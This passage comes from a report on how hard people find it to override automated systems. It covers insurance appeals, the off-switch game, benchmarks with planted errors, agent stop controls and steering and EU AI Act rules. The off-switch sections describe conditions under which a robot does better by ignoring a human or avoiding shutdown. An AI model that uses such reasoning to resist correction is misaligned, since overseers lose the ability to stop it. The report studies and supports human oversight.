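| Wrong and reversed on appeal | 8 | 8 |
| Wrong and never appealed | 4.5 | 63 |
| Total wrong | 12.5 | 71 |
| Correction rate | 64% | 11% |

People don't choose at random which refusals to appeal. If they mostly appeal the strongest cases, the unchallenged refusals are less likely to be wrong, and the error rate can't exceed the 80% of appeals that people win. That assumption is reasonable, but it may fail when people are very ill. Some patients with excellent cases may be too weak to appeal, and a doctor's office that appeals routinely may pursue doubtful ones.

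Some of KFF's figures suggest that many unchallenged refusals would be reversed on appeal. The share of refusals appealed rose from 7.5% in 2019 to 11.5% in 2024, yet insurers reversed more than 80% of the appealed refusals every year. If the extra appeals had succeeded only half the time, the share reversed would have fallen to about 70%. However, insurers may have been refusing different kinds of request by 2024. Comparing insurers also doesn't support the idea that people appeal only their best cases. Kaiser had the lowest share of refusals appealed, at 1.6%, and the lowest share of those reversed, at 51%. But Kaiser generally runs its own hospitals, so its refusals may be unlike those of other insurers.

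A reversal doesn't prove that the original refusal was a mistake, because the first request may have lacked documents that the doctor supplied later. In that case, the insurer would have been right on the evidence it had, even though the patient needed the treatment. The example's lower bound of 8% assumes that every reversal corrected a mistake.

Reversal rates also depend on how the appeals process works. In 2025, large insurers reversed 67% of appealed refusals in Medicare Advantage, compared with 47% in Medicaid managed care, which covers people on low incomes, and 43% in Affordable Care Act plans. When a Medicare Advantage insurer upholds a refusal, the case automatically goes to an independent reviewer. The health department's inspector general has suggested, as KFF notes, that the automatic review encourages insurers to look at appeals more carefully. A high reversal rate could therefore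 partly reflect a good appeals process.

Reviewers could get the missing information by auditing a random sample of the refusals that nobody appealed, using the full medical records to decide each case afresh. Suppose they checked 400 and found that 30% were wrong. The overall error rate would then be 8% + 0.9 × 30% = 35%, with a margin of error of about four percentage points. Without the audit, the rate could be anywhere from 8% to 98%.

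The reviewers could also record whether each refusal was wrong on the original paperwork or only in light of the full records. Ideally they wouldn't know whether a case had already gone to appeal, so the audit should include some that had. The result would still depend on their judgement, and doctors can disagree about how much rehabilitation a patient needs.

A proposed federal rule would make insurers publish the number of appeals as well as percentages, and a pilot program is gathering figures by type of service. These data would show where people contest refusals most, but not how many uncontested refusals were wrong.

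### Learning from silence

An automated system that learns from being overruled has the same problem. An override is a clear signal, but the system also needs some way to interpret the cases where nobody overrides it.

Suppose 20% of a system's defaults are wrong, and people never override the right ones. If people override 90% of the wrong ones, then out of 100 defaults they override 18 and leave 82 alone, two of which are wrong. A default that nobody has overridden then has a 2.4% chance (2 ÷ 82) of being wrong. If people override only 20% of the wrong ones, they leave 96 alone, 16 of which are wrong, and the chance is 16.7%. In that case, the lack of an override is only weak evidence that a default is right, because the chance of an error was 20% to begin with.

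Bayes' rule gives the general result. If a share *p* of defaults are wrong and people override a share *r* of those, then

P(wrong | no override) = p(1 − r) ÷ (1 − pr)

The override rate a system records is *p* × *r*, the share of defaults that are wrong times the share of those errors that people correct. A low rate can therefore mean that errors are rare or that people seldom correct them. Suppose the system's designers assume that people correct 90% of errors, when the true figure is 20%. From four overrides per 100 defaults, the system would calculate that about 4.4 defaults were wrong and that people missed 0.4 of them. It would then estimate a 0.5% chance that a default nobody overrides is wrong, when the true chance is 16.7%.

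The designers could also mistake added friction for better performance. If a new menu made the override harder to find and *r* fell from 90% to 20%, overrides would drop from 18 to 4 per 100 even though the system made just as many errors.

Watching for longer helps only sometimes. If each person has an independent 20% chance of overriding a wrong default each time it appears, ten appearances without an override reduce the chance that it is wrong to 2.6%. But the 20% could instead be an average over one person in five who always overrides wrong defaults and four who never do, perhaps because they think the control is broken, as some Delaware students did. In that case, the chance of error is 16.7% after one appearance without an override and stays there after ten or a thousand, because anyone who accepts a wrong default once will accept it every time.

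### The off-switch game

*The Off-Switch Game* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan, Abbeel and Russell, 2017) studies when a machine has reason to let a person overrule it. In the model, a robot is considering an action worth U to a human, where U is negative if the action would do harm. The human knows U. The robot aims to do what is best for the human, but it can only estimate how likely each value of U is.

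The robot moves first and has three choices. It can act at once, which is worth E[U] on average. It can switch itself off, which is worth 0. Or it can propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. A human who always chooses correctly will allow the action if U is positive and switch the robot off if U is negative, so waiting is worth E[max(U, 0)].

Waiting for the human's decision is never worse than either alternative, and it is strictly better if the robot thinks the action's value, U, could be positive or negative. For example, if the action has a 60% chance of being worth 10 and a 40% chance of being worth −10, acting at once is worth 0.6 × 10 − 0.4 × 10 = 2. Waiting is worth 6, because the human allows the action if it is good and stops it if it is harmful. The robot has a reason to leave the switch working because it learns from the human's decision.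 If it were certain that the action was good, it would gain nothing by waiting.

The robot has less reason to wait if the human makes mistakes. If the human in the example chooses wrongly with probability ε, waiting is worth 6 − 10ε. At an error rate of 20%, waiting is worth 4, which is still better than acting at once, but above 40% the robot does better by ignoring the human. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues reached the same general conclusion with a human who is more likely to make small mistakes than large ones. The robot's reason to defer grows with its uncertainty and shrinks with the amount of human error it expects.

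The human can also be badly informed. In *The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game*, Garber, Subramani and colleagues (2024) showed that when the robot knows things the human doesn't, the best strategy is sometimes for the robot to avoid shutdown, even if the human is perfectly rational.

### Adding a cost to the switch

In the original game, using the switch is free. Suppose instead that it costs the human an amount *c* in effort or money. The human will then use it only to prevent harm greater than *c*, and waiting is worth E[max(U, −c)]. In the same example:

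| Robot's choice | Switch is free | Switch costs 3 | Switch costs 10 or more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Act at once | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Switch itself off | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Propose and wait | 6 | 4.8 | 2 |

Waiting never becomes worse than acting at once, because the human can always leave the switch alone, which takes no effort. But the advantage of waiting shrinks as the switch gets harder to use. Once using the switch is as bad for the human as the harm it would prevent, the advantage is gone, and the switch no longer protects anybody even though it still works.

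Friction can also give the robot a reason to hold back. A riskier action might have equal chances of being worth 2 or −10. If using the off switch loses nothing, proposing the action and waiting for the human's decision is worth 1, so the robot should propose it. If using the switch loses 3, waiting is worth −0.5, and the robot should switch itself off instead. A system should therefore attempt fewer risky actions when it is hard to overrule.

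The effort of pressing the switch also changes what the robot can learn when the human doesn't press it. *Reward-rational (implicit) choice* (Jeon, Milli and Dragan, 2020) treats doing nothing as one of the human's choices, so not pressing the switch is evidence about what the human wants. If pressing it takes no effort and the human is perfectly rational, not pressing it means that the action isn't harmful. If the effort is as bad for the human as 3 units of harm, not pressing it means only that the harm is no greater than 3. A robot that ignored the effort would wrongly infer that people approve of the small harms they put up with.

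Being asked for a decision also burdens the human, even one who approves. In *Human Compatible* (2019), Stuart Russell adds a burden of this kind to the game, and the robot then asks only when it is uncertain enough to justify the interruption. In the first example, where using the switch is effortless, asking raises the value from 2 to 6, so it is worthwhile if the interruption subtracts less than 4. If using the switch subtracts 3, asking raises the value by only 2.8. Making an override harder therefore also weakens the case for asking permission.

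Schulze and Evans (2018) studied a related problem in *Active Reinforcement Learning with Monte-Carlo Tree Search*. Their learning agent incurs a penalty each time it observes how well an action turned out, so it has to weigh that penalty against how much the feedback would improve later decisions. This agent can at least detect when it has received no feedback, unlike a system that counts silence as approval.

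### When people really are satisfied

People often leave a default alone because they are happy with it. KFF counts partial approvals as refusals, such as when an insurer approves only ten of 14 requested therapy sessions. Partial approvals made up 27% of Medicare Advantage refusals in 2024. A patient who has recovered after ten sessions may not want the rest. Other patients may accept that the insurer was right, or find that a cheaper treatment works just as well. Similarly, people who never open a social media feed without profiling may prefer the profiled one.

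Few overrides are good evidence that people are satisfied with a default when they notice it, know how to override it, and would gain much more from overriding it than the effort required. The claim that few overrides always mean hidden frustration cannot be disproved, because no number of overrides, however low, would be evidence against it.

An experiment could help separate satisfaction from friction. A regulator could offer randomly chosen refused patients someone to prepare and file an appeal for free. If patients had been staying silent because they were satisfied, few would accept. Suppose instead that the share of refusals appealed rose from 10% to 40%. If 80% of appeals still succeeded, the minimum share of refusals that were wrong would rise from 8% to 32%. If only 10% of the additional appeals succeeded, the minimum would rise to only 11%, and most of the new appeals would have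 been weak cases attracted by free help.

Researchers could also find out what patients did after a refusal they didn't appeal. A patient who then paid thousands of dollars for the treatment still wanted it, though this doesn't show that the insurer should have covered it. Payment records wouldn't distinguish patients who couldn't afford the treatment from those who no longer wanted it, so researchers would have to ask patients why they didn't pay.

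## How override friction could be benchmarked

A benchmark has to use defaults that testers already know to be right or wrong and record what people do about each one, because a count of overrides doesn't show how many wrong defaults people left alone. No accepted benchmark does this yet, so the procedure here is a proposal. It borrows from audits of government services, a lawsuit over cancelling subscriptions, and a standard method in psychology.

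### A proposed procedure

1. State what the system does by default, who would override it, and which behaviour is wrong by whose wishes.
2. List every route by which that person could override the system.
3. For each route, record the steps, time, knowledge, money and permission it takes.
4. Use the override and check whether it works, how fast, and for how long.

The description has to be specific enough to test. "The email agent is hard to control" is too vague, but a tester can work with "an office manager wants to stop the agent sending a reply that offers a discount". The tester also has to specify who is trying to override the system, because a process can suit one person and burden another. In *System wide regulatory and customer transformation*, Galassi and Owers report that ten teams in the New South Wales government examined their procedures for handling complaints, and some had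 to weigh the burden on the person complaining against the burden on the employee accused.

The list of routes should include slow ones and ones that people would expect to exist, even if they don't. Amazon used to let people join Prime, its paid membership, on a Fire TV but not cancel there, according to the US Federal Trade Commission's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Civil Penalties, Monetary Relief, and Other Equitable Relief* (2023). A tester who only used a laptop would not notice the missing route.

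The recorded time should include looking for the control and waiting for an answer. Knowledge is harder to quantify, but the tester can list what a person has to know, such as the name of a setting, and survey users to see how many know it. The monetary costs are fees and lost rewards. Choukhmane's estimate of $250 for changing a savings rate already includes effort and attention, so adding a figure like that to the recorded minutes would count the same burden twice.

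To find out how long an override lasts, the tester should check it again after restarting the app, the next day, and after a software update. Facebook's non-profiled feed would have passed a single check, even though the app later switched people back.

### Audits of government services

The closest existing method is the *sludge audit*, which the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed in *Sludge Audits* as a way for institutions to catalogue needless frictions. New South Wales turned the idea into a working method and has carried out more than 110 audits. In 2023 the state and the OECD began training other governments, and 16 teams from 14 countries completed their own audits.

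An auditor maps each step someone takes to get a service, then works out how long each step takes and how much that time costs the person and the government. According to the NSW Government's *Making government easier by eliminating ‘sludge’*, the auditor also rates each step on a set of scales. Audits can cover psychological burdens too. The OECD's *Fixing frictions* lists four: searching for information, deciding between options, the mental work of meeting requirements, and emotions such as stress or stigma.

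A benchmark should record what the interface tells people as well as how long the override takes, because people decide whether to override a system based on how hard they expect it to be. The OECD's *Reducing friction in public services* describes how Brazil's government noticed that many people gave up while recovering their account for online public services. Near the end of the process, a message told them to expect a 48-hour wait, although the real wait was under 30 minutes.

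Sludge audits weren't designed to measure overrides. They usually begin with someone who already wants something, such as a licence, so they don't test whether people notice that an automated system has done something wrong. They also don't produce a correction rate, because nobody knows how many people should have started the process but didn't. Atzori (2025) writes in *Measuring Administrative Friction* that existing definitions of sludge and models for auditing it are vague and hard to apply.

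Part of the vagueness comes from defining sludge as *unjustified* friction, which requires the auditor to judge whether a burden is justified while measuring it. The NSW Government accepts that some friction is justified, since nobody should be able to delete all the files on a computer with one click. A benchmark could avoid this problem by measuring all friction first and leaving debate about how much there should be until afterwards.

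### Counting clicks at Amazon

In its case against Amazon, the FTC described cancelling Prime as a "four-page, six-click, fifteen-option" process, while joining took one or two clicks. Amazon called the cancellation process Iliad and used it from 2016 until spring 2023, shortly before the FTC sued.

These counts are easy to understand and check, but they depend on where the tester starts. The FTC's count of four pages includes the page where members managed their subscription. The U.S. District Court for the Western District of Washington's *Order* (2025) counts only the three pages after it, each of which required members to confirm that they wanted to cancel. Neither count includes the work of finding the cancellation process. From Amazon's home page, members had to open a menu and choose the eleventh link in its third column. A benchmark therefore needs a fixed starting point, such as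 the screen people are usually on when they notice the problem.

Click counts also don't measure how clearly buttons are labelled. According to the FTC, pressing "End Membership" took members to the first page of Iliad without ending their membership. Someone who pressed it and closed the browser could have thought they had cancelled. The next page had a button labelled "Cancel My Benefits", which led to another page. Amazon changed the label to "Continue to Cancel" in 2021 after the European Commission raised concerns, and made the same change in the United States in October 2022. The new label probably helped some people finish cancelling, but it didn't change the number of clicks.

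When Amazon shortened Iliad, its Prime cancellation process, in 2023, it removed a page of discounts and warnings. According to MediaPost, the FTC still counted five clicks to cancel on a desktop computer, only one fewer than before. The improvement may have been larger than the click count suggests, because members no longer had to read that page.

Cancellations are a more direct measure of Iliad's effect. Vice reports that they fell by 14% after Amazon introduced the process, according to internal documents obtained by Insider. But that drop could include members who gave up, wrongly thought they had cancelled, or were glad to accept a discount. Amazon could have isolated the friction's effect by showing all members the same offers on one page and giving a random half of the members a button there to cancel immediately.

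Amazon settled the case in September 2025 for $2.5 billion without admitting or denying the allegations, according to the law firm Willkie (2025). The FTC announced that, under the settlement, cancelling must not be "difficult, costly, or time-consuming", and people must be able to cancel by the same method they used to join. These conditions cover much more than the number of clicks, and would rule out the old arrangement on Fire TV, for example. Somebody still has to decide how long counts as time-consuming, and measurements from ordinary users would help.

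### Three levels of evidence

The easiest way to gather evidence is *inspection*, in which a tester works through the interface with a checklist. Inspection can reveal a lockout, a button that does nothing, or a setting that resets itself, but not how many people would find the override button.

Timed trials with ordinary users can show how hard an automated system is to override. Testers might ask 100 people to stop an agent from sending an email, then record how many succeed and how long they take. Trying a process can also surprise the people who run it. An employee of Heritage NSW, the agency that protects historic places, tried to nominate an item for the State Heritage Register and found the process nearly impossible to navigate.

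If a trial's tester tells people to stop the agent, they already know that something is wrong. A more realistic trial gives them an ordinary task, such as dealing with a day's email, and lets them discover the agent's mistakes themselves. The difference between the two results shows how much overriding the agent depends on noticing a mistake and deciding it is worth correcting.

The strongest evidence comes from *field experiments*, in which people use the system for their own purposes and researchers randomly vary how hard it is to override. For example, half the users might have a stop button on the main screen, while the rest have to open a menu to reach it. If the groups are otherwise alike, the difference in how often they correct the system is the effect of the menu.

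An experiment with more groups could estimate separate factors in the correction rate. One group would get no help, a second would get an alert whenever the default was wrong, and a third would get the alert with instructions for overriding it. With the invented probabilities used to introduce the four-factor model, their correction rates would be about 22%, 36% and 45%. Dividing 22 by 36 gives roughly 0.6, the probability of noticing, and dividing 36 by 45 gives 0.8, the probability of knowing how. If the factors depend on each other, these ratios no longer match the average probabilities, but the experiment still shows designers how much an alert or instructions would help.

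A field experiment would need about 1,100 people in each group, with one wrong default each, to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the correction rate from 25% to 20%. Showing each person ten wrong defaults wouldn't reduce that number to 110, because someone who misses the first is likely to miss others too. Most organisations would therefore have to rely on inspection and trials, and reserve field experiments for systems with many users or serious risks.

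### Planted errors and correct defaults

A *planted error* is a wrong action that testers insert on purpose, so they know how many there are to catch. If 200 people each face one planted error and 50 successfully override it, the correction rate is 25%, with a margin of error of about six percentage points.

The rate at which people catch planted errors applies only to similar errors. People will catch an email addressed to the wrong company more often than one that gets a price slightly wrong. Testers should therefore base the planted errors on real incidents, include some that are hard to spot, and report the rate for each kind separately.

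Testers should also keep the planted errors about as rare as real ones, because people who see a mistake in every third email will soon start checking all of them. This requires a large test, since planting 200 errors at a rate of one in 50 takes 10,000 actions.

The other 9,800 actions matter too, because someone who rejected everything the agent did would have a perfect correction rate but get no use from the agent. Testers can also count mistaken overrides if they include actions they know to be right. If people override 50 of the 200 wrong actions and 98 of the 9,800 right ones, the correction rate is 25% and the rate of mistaken overrides is 1%. Even so, about two-thirds of all their overrides are mistaken, because there are so many more right actions than wrong ones.

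Planting errors can do harm and isn't always justified. Nobody should insert a wrong drug order into a real patient's record to see whether the doctor notices. Anthropic's study of 1,053 testers avoided damage by changing only the text of a command on the screen. Similarly, a test of an email agent could show the user a planted reply but never send it to the customer, who hasn't agreed to take part.

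Users should agree to a test in advance, but telling them exactly what to look for would spoil it. Testers can say that some actions over the next month will be part of a study, then explain everything afterwards. Someone who knows about planted errors may dismiss a real one as part of the test, so emergency controls need separate drills that everyone knows about.

Varying the difficulty of overrides at random can also hurt people, as it did in Philadelphia by delaying treatments. Researchers should restrict such experiments to reversible actions, give everyone a quick way out, and decide in advance when to stop. For refusals of medical care, they can audit a random sample of real cases instead of planting errors.

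### Separating judgement from caution

A high correction rate can mean that people are good at telling right actions from wrong ones, or just that they refuse a lot. *Signal detection theory* can separate these explanations. In its simplest form, each action gives the reviewer some impression of danger. Dangerous actions usually, but not always, make a stronger impression than safe ones. The reviewer refuses any action whose impression exceeds a personal threshold.

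If both sets of impressions follow bell curves of the same width, the distance between their centres measures how well the reviewer can tell the actions apart. This distance is called *sensitivity*, or d′ ("d prime"):

d′ = z(share of wrong actions refused) − z(share of right actions refused)

The function z converts a percentage into the point on a standard bell curve with that percentage of the area below it. For example, z(50%) is 0, the centre of the curve. Someone who refuses wrong and right actions at the same rate has a d′ of 0, whatever that rate is.

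For a rough illustration, Anthropic's testers refused 13.6% of the planted dangerous commands, and users of Claude Code refused 3% of all permission prompts:

d′ = z(13.6%) − z(3%) ≈ −1.10 − (−1.88) ≈ 0.8

A d′ of 0.8 is low. Reviewers with this sensitivity could catch half of the dangerous commands by being more cautious, but they would also refuse about 22% of the safe ones. With hundreds of prompts a day, few reviewers would put up with that. Making the prompts clearer could help more than telling reviewers to be careful, because dangerous commands would be easier to recognise.

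But 0.8 doesn't measure anybody's sensitivity, because the 13.6% comes from paid testers in a test environment and the 3% comes from ordinary users doing their own work. The 3% also includes commands that users were right to refuse. The testers' d′ would be about 1.2 if they had refused 1% of safe commands, and about 0.3 if they had refused 8%. A benchmark has to measure both percentages in the same people, under the same conditions.

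### What existing tests of AI agents cover

In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) collected information about 30 widely used agents, including how users can stop them. They found documented ways to pause or stop 20 of the agents. Four agents that can work autonomously had no documented way to pause or stop them: Alibaba MobileAgent, HubSpot Breeze, IBM watsonx and n8n. Users of two browser agents, Browser Use and Perplexity's Comet, couldn't easily intervene until the agent had finished.

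Some business platforms could only stop all their agents at once or withdraw the whole deployment. This may take one click, but a company with ten agents would have to interrupt nine that were working properly to stop one that wasn't, so a manager might let a minor error continue.

The Index covers agents as they were at the end of 2025 and relies on public documents and correspondence with developers. Staufer and colleagues explored some products through accounts and demonstrations but didn't test how the agents behaved. So a documented stop button might not work, and some agents might have stop buttons that their documents don't mention. The Index is a good starting point for deciding which controls to inspect.

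*HumanAgencyBench* (Sturgeon, Samuelson and colleagues, 2025) tests the behaviour of AI assistants through their written replies. Language models generate the user requests and grade the replies. The benchmark measures six tendencies: asking clarifying questions, avoiding manipulation of users' values, correcting misinformation, deferring important decisions, encouraging learning and maintaining social boundaries. Assistants that ask questions and defer decisions may need fewer overrides, but none of the six measures whether a person can stop or undo an action, and the users are simulated. The MIT Media Lab's *Introducing the Open Benchmark of AI Impact on Humans (ImpactBench)* describes a newer benchmark that examines AI's effects on people over multi-turn conversations.

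User satisfaction ratings could be a misleading measure of override friction, though they would be simpler to collect. *Who's in Charge?*, a study of 1.5 million conversations on Claude.ai, looked for exchanges that could weaken people's control over their own lives, such as those in which the AI wrote personal messages that users appeared to send word for word. Users gave higher ratings to exchanges with more potential to weaken their control. They may have been pleased with the help at the time, so a high rating doesn't show that they would have noticed or corrected a problem.

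Neither the Index nor HumanAgencyBench interrupts an agent during a task. A benchmark could do this by sending a stop order at a random moment and recording how long the agent keeps acting, how many more actions it takes, and whether any agents it started keep working. The tester should also check what the agent leaves behind. If it stops halfway through moving a folder, the user may have to work out which files are where.

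Companies could also publish stop times. In *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026), OpenAI reported that a central system can stop a job's model output within 35 seconds of a halt order. Outsiders can compare this figure with other companies' figures and with later tests. However, it describes the company's control over its own jobs, not how quickly a customer can stop an agent. Stopping the output also doesn't reverse anything the agent has already done, and an agent that acts every five seconds could take seven more actions during those 35 seconds.

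The system's 35-second delay begins only when a person or an automatic monitor gives the order. If a person takes ten minutes to notice a problem and 20 seconds to reach the control, the agent runs for 655 seconds in total. The system's delay is about 5% of that, so halving it would hardly help. If a monitor detects the problem within a second, the system's delay is nearly all of the total. A benchmark should therefore report the time from the first wrong action to the last, as well as the system's response time.

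### A scorecard for an email agent

Suppose an email agent answers 40 customers a day for an office manager. It shows each reply for 60 seconds, then sends it unless the manager cancels. About once a day it offers a discount that the manager wouldn't approve. That makes about 20 wrong replies and 780 right ones in a month of 20 working days.

In a hypothetical trial, one group of managers can only cancel individual replies, while another can only write a standing rule, such as "never offer discounts", at the start of the month.

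| | Cancel one reply | Write a standing rule |
|---|---|---|
| Steps | 1 click | 7 clicks and a typed sentence |
| Time for the override itself | 4 seconds | 3 minutes |
| Knowledge | Spotting the error within 60 seconds | Knowing that rules exist and where to write them |
| Money | None | None |
| Permission | None | An administrator's approval |
| Takes effect | At once | Next working day |
| Lasts | For that reply | Until someone removes the rule |
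| Managers who used it unprompted | 50% | 15% |
| Wrong replies each of them stopped | 10 of 20 | 18 of 20 |
| Right replies each of them stopped | 4 of 780 | 10 of 780 |
| Correction rate for the whole group | 25% | 14% |

A company might want to reduce override friction to a single score. Suppose it gives one point for each click, one for every ten seconds, and ten points for needing permission. Cancelling a reply scores 1.4 points and writing a rule scores 35, so writing the rule looks 25 times as hard.

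The comparison changes over a month. A manager who relies on cancelling has to glance at all 800 replies, which takes 40 minutes at three seconds each and stops half of the wrong ones. Writing the rule takes three minutes and stops 90% of them. For a manager who knows about rules, writing one is therefore much less work, even though it has the worse score. But the rule also blocks more right replies, because the manager would have approved some of the discounts.

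Across the whole group, cancelling still corrects more errors, because far more managers use it. The best choice depends on whether the company is advising one well-informed manager or designing for everyone. The company can also see from the separate entries, but not from the total, that it might help to put a "never offer discounts" button next to "cancel". A manager who spotted one wrong reply could then prevent the next.

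A total score may not show that users are locked out. If the administrator never approves any rules, writing a rule still scores 35 points, but its correction rate is zero.

A New South Wales team found a real example of this problem when it audited a login page. People who had forgotten their password could either reset it or ask for a temporary one-time code. Timing one login would have favoured the code, but the NSW Government's *The world’s first sludge-a-thon to eliminate sludge and improve customer experience* reports that the code, though quicker at the time, made for a worse experience in the long run.

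### How a benchmark could go wrong

Once a benchmark affects sales or fines, designers will try to improve their scores. If it counts clicks, they can cram three pages of options onto one long page, or remove a confirmation step that prevented accidents. They can also make a stop button work in one click but put it where few people look. Correction rates are harder to manipulate, but designers who know which errors the testers plant could write warnings for only those errors. Testers should keep some of the planted errors secret and replace them regularly.

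Expert testers can make a system look easier to override than it is for most people. A software engineer may find an agent's settings in ten seconds because they know where similar products keep them. Experts are useful for finding every way to override the system and checking whether an override works, but the times and correction rates should come from ordinary users. Even people who volunteer for a study of AI agents may know more about them than most people do.

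Novelty can distort the results in either direction. People may watch a new agent closely for a few days and then relax, so a one-hour trial would overstate the correction rate. They may also override faster as they learn the controls, so a short trial would overstate how long an override takes. Testers should run some trials for several weeks and report the first and last weeks separately. They should also record the software version, because an update can move a button or change a default.

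Averages can hide the people who have the most trouble. Suppose 90 people stop an agent in ten seconds, and ten people who use screen readers take five minutes. The average is 39 seconds, which is far from either group's time, and the median is ten seconds, which doesn't reflect the second group's difficulty at all. If those ten people give up, and the tester averages only the successful attempts, the result improves to ten seconds even though a tenth of users failed to stop the agent.

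In the New South Wales benchmarking of complaint procedures, the time for each stage varied widely around the average. One team in the OECD's training programme estimated a range of times, instead of an average, for people who have difficulty living independently. A benchmark of override friction should likewise publish how long the slowest tenth of users took and how many never finished.

A benchmark also has to recruit enough disabled and older people to report their results separately. A trial of 100 people that matched the general population might include only five who use a particular aid, such as a screen reader or voice control. If all five managed to stop the agent, the true failure rate among users of that aid could still be as high as 45%.

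## How easy an override should be

A benchmark can show that one override takes ten seconds and another ten minutes, but the quicker one isn't always better. An easier override helps people correct wrong defaults, but it also makes right ones easier to override. The best level of friction depends on how often people leave wrong defaults in place or override right ones, and how much harm each mistake does.

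### Adding up the losses

Suppose a bank's software holds payments that look like scams, and the customer can release them. Holding the payment is the default. The default is wrong if the payment is genuine, and releasing money to a scammer is a mistaken override. The standard is what the customer would want if they knew who was receiving the money. The best level of friction is the one with the lowest expected loss:

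expected loss = wrong defaults left uncorrected + mistaken overrides + effort spent

For each held payment, the formula is

L = p(1 − r)H + (1 − p)mM + [pr + (1 − p)m]c

- *p* is the share of defaults that are wrong, and *r* is the correction rate.
- *H* is the harm from a wrong default that stays in place.
- *m* is the share of right defaults that people override, and *M* is the harm each time they do.
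- *c* is the effort of one override, converted into money.

The last term counts only completed overrides. It would be larger if it also included the time people spend on overrides they abandon and on checking defaults they leave unchanged.

In an invented example, the software holds 1,000 payments, of which 900 are genuine. Each genuine payment that stays blocked costs $50 in late fees and inconvenience, and each scam costs $300.

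| | Low friction: one tap | Medium: questions about the payment | High: phone call to the bank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Genuine payments released | 95% | 85% | 50% |
| Scam payments released | 50% | 20% | 10% |
| Effort per release | $0.10 | $1 | $10 |
| Loss from genuine payments left blocked | $2,250 | $6,750 | $22,500 |
| Loss from scams | $15,000 | $6,000 | $3,000 |
| Total effort | $90 | $785 | $4,600 |
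| Expected loss | $17,340 | $13,535 | $30,100 |

The questions do best because they stop many scams while letting most genuine payments through. The phone call stops a few more scams, but it blocks so many genuine payments that it does worse than a single tap.

Leaving effort aside, extra friction is worthwhile if

(1 − p) × (fall in m) × M > p × (fall in r) × H

Replacing the tap with questions prevents 30 scams, which saves $9,000. It also leaves another 90 genuine payments blocked, which costs $4,500.

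Changing one assumption at a time can change which level is best:

| Change to the example | Low | Medium | High | Best level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $17,300 | $13,500 | $30,100 | Medium |
| 98% of held payments are genuine | $5,500 | $9,400 | $30,000 | Low |
| 50% of held payments are genuine | $76,300 | $34,300 | $30,500 | High |
| A blocked genuine payment costs $500 | $37,600 | $74,300 | $232,600 | Low |
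| A scam costs $3,000 | $152,300 | $67,500 | $57,100 | High |
| Customers are good at spotting scams | $5,300 | $9,000 | $28,200 | Low |

The more often the default is wrong, the easier it should be to override. Higher stakes can raise or lower the best level of friction, depending on whether leaving a wrong default in place does more harm than overriding a right one. The skilled customers in the last row release only 10%, 5% and 4% of scams at the three levels, so friction can prevent few mistakes. A bank that wanted to give these customers an easier override would have to test their skill, because people who fall for scams may also feel confident.

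The kind of friction matters too. A question like "Has someone phoned and told you to move this money?" might help a customer recognise a scam. A one-minute wait could take as long without giving them any new information. The nearly hard stop in the Philadelphia drug-order trial reduced risky prescribing but also delayed treatment that patients needed, so designers have to measure both *r* and *m*.

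### Override limits in cars

Car regulations limit how hard some overrides can be. UN Regulation No. 79 requires that drivers can override steering assistance at any time by a deliberate action. One form of assistance, corrective steering, briefly adjusts a car's steering, for example to keep it in its lane. The Australian Government's *Australian Design Rule 90/00* (2018), which reproduces the regulation, limits the force needed to override corrective steering to 50 newtons, roughly the force needed to hold up a five-kilogram weight. UNECE, the UN commission that publishes the regulation, set the same limit for emergency steering in a 2018 amendment.

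An earlier draft of the rules on automated steering required manufacturers to suppress "excessive intervention" by the system. OICA, the car manufacturers' organisation, proposed objective thresholds in its *Proposal for alternate wording of the draft UN R79 ACSF provisions on excessive intervention* (2016). Later, OICA and the parts suppliers' association CLEPA tested a force of 50 newtons on a bench, and all the participants agreed it was easy to handle. But people on a test bench know they will have to push against the wheel. A frail driver might find the same force harder to handle when the car steers unexpectedly.

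Regulation No. 79 also requires a car to show a visual warning for at least one second each time its corrective steering system intervenes. If the system relies on lane markings, the car must also sound a warning when an intervention lasts more than ten seconds, or when a second intervention occurs within three minutes and the driver isn't steering.

UN Regulation No. 157 covers automated lane keeping, which drives the car on roads such as motorways until the driver needs to take over. An accidental override is especially dangerous here because the driver may not be watching the road. Steering therefore overrides the system only if it exceeds a threshold of force and duration. The manufacturer chooses this threshold and has to justify it to the testing body. The threshold must also account for whether the driver is attentive, based on signs such as where they are looking. The control for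 turning the system off needs a safeguard against accidental deactivation, such as requiring a double press. UNECE's *UN R157* (2026), a proposed amendment, would exempt lane-keeping systems approved under a separate UN regulation on automated driving.

A standard may need an upper limit on the effort an override takes, so that people can override a system when they want to, and a lower limit, so that they don't do it by accident. Suppose accidental knocks to a steering wheel reach 15 newtons, and the weakest drivers can comfortably apply 40. Any threshold between those figures would work for all drivers. But if knocks can reach 45 newtons, no threshold based on force alone will work. Requiring the driver to keep pushing for a moment could solve this, because a knock is usually brief.

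A standard for AI agents could set similar limits on a stop control. For example, it might require that people can reach the control within two seconds, and that it can't be triggered by a key they often press by mistake.

### Article 14 of the EU AI Act

European AI law has no equivalent of the 50-newton limit. Article 14 of the AI Act applies to high-risk systems, which include some of the software used in hiring and in medical devices. Developers must design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. According to the European Commission's *Article 14*, the people overseeing a system must be able to:

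- decide not to use it
- disregard, override or reverse its output
- interrupt it with a stop button or similar procedure that brings it to a safe halt.

A recruiter using software that scores job applicants might ignore a score, interview someone the software rejected, or withdraw a rejection already sent. A manager might stop the software after noticing that it was rejecting everyone from one university.

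Article 14 also requires developers to help overseers understand the system's limits and stay aware of *automation bias*, the tendency to rely too much on a system's output. It gives the power to override to the people an organisation assigns to oversee the system, not to everyone the system affects, such as a rejected applicant. It doesn't limit how many clicks or minutes an override can take, since its requirements apply "as appropriate and proportionate".

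*Regulation (EU) 2026/1744*, adopted in July 2026, postponed these obligations. Article 14 will apply from 2 December 2027 to the high-risk uses listed in Annex III of the Act, such as hiring, and from 2 August 2028 to high-risk AI covered by the EU product laws in Annex I, including those on medical devices. Systems on the market by the relevant date are exempt unless their design later changes significantly. Those intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

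One reason for the delay was that technical standards weren't ready. The European standard on human oversight, prEN 18229-3, is a draft. DIN, Germany's standards institute, opened it for public comment from August to October (*AI trustworthiness framework*, 2026). The draft's contents list includes separate clauses on disregarding, overriding and reversing output, and on reaching a safe state. It also lists a "reaction timeframe" and testing for automation bias.

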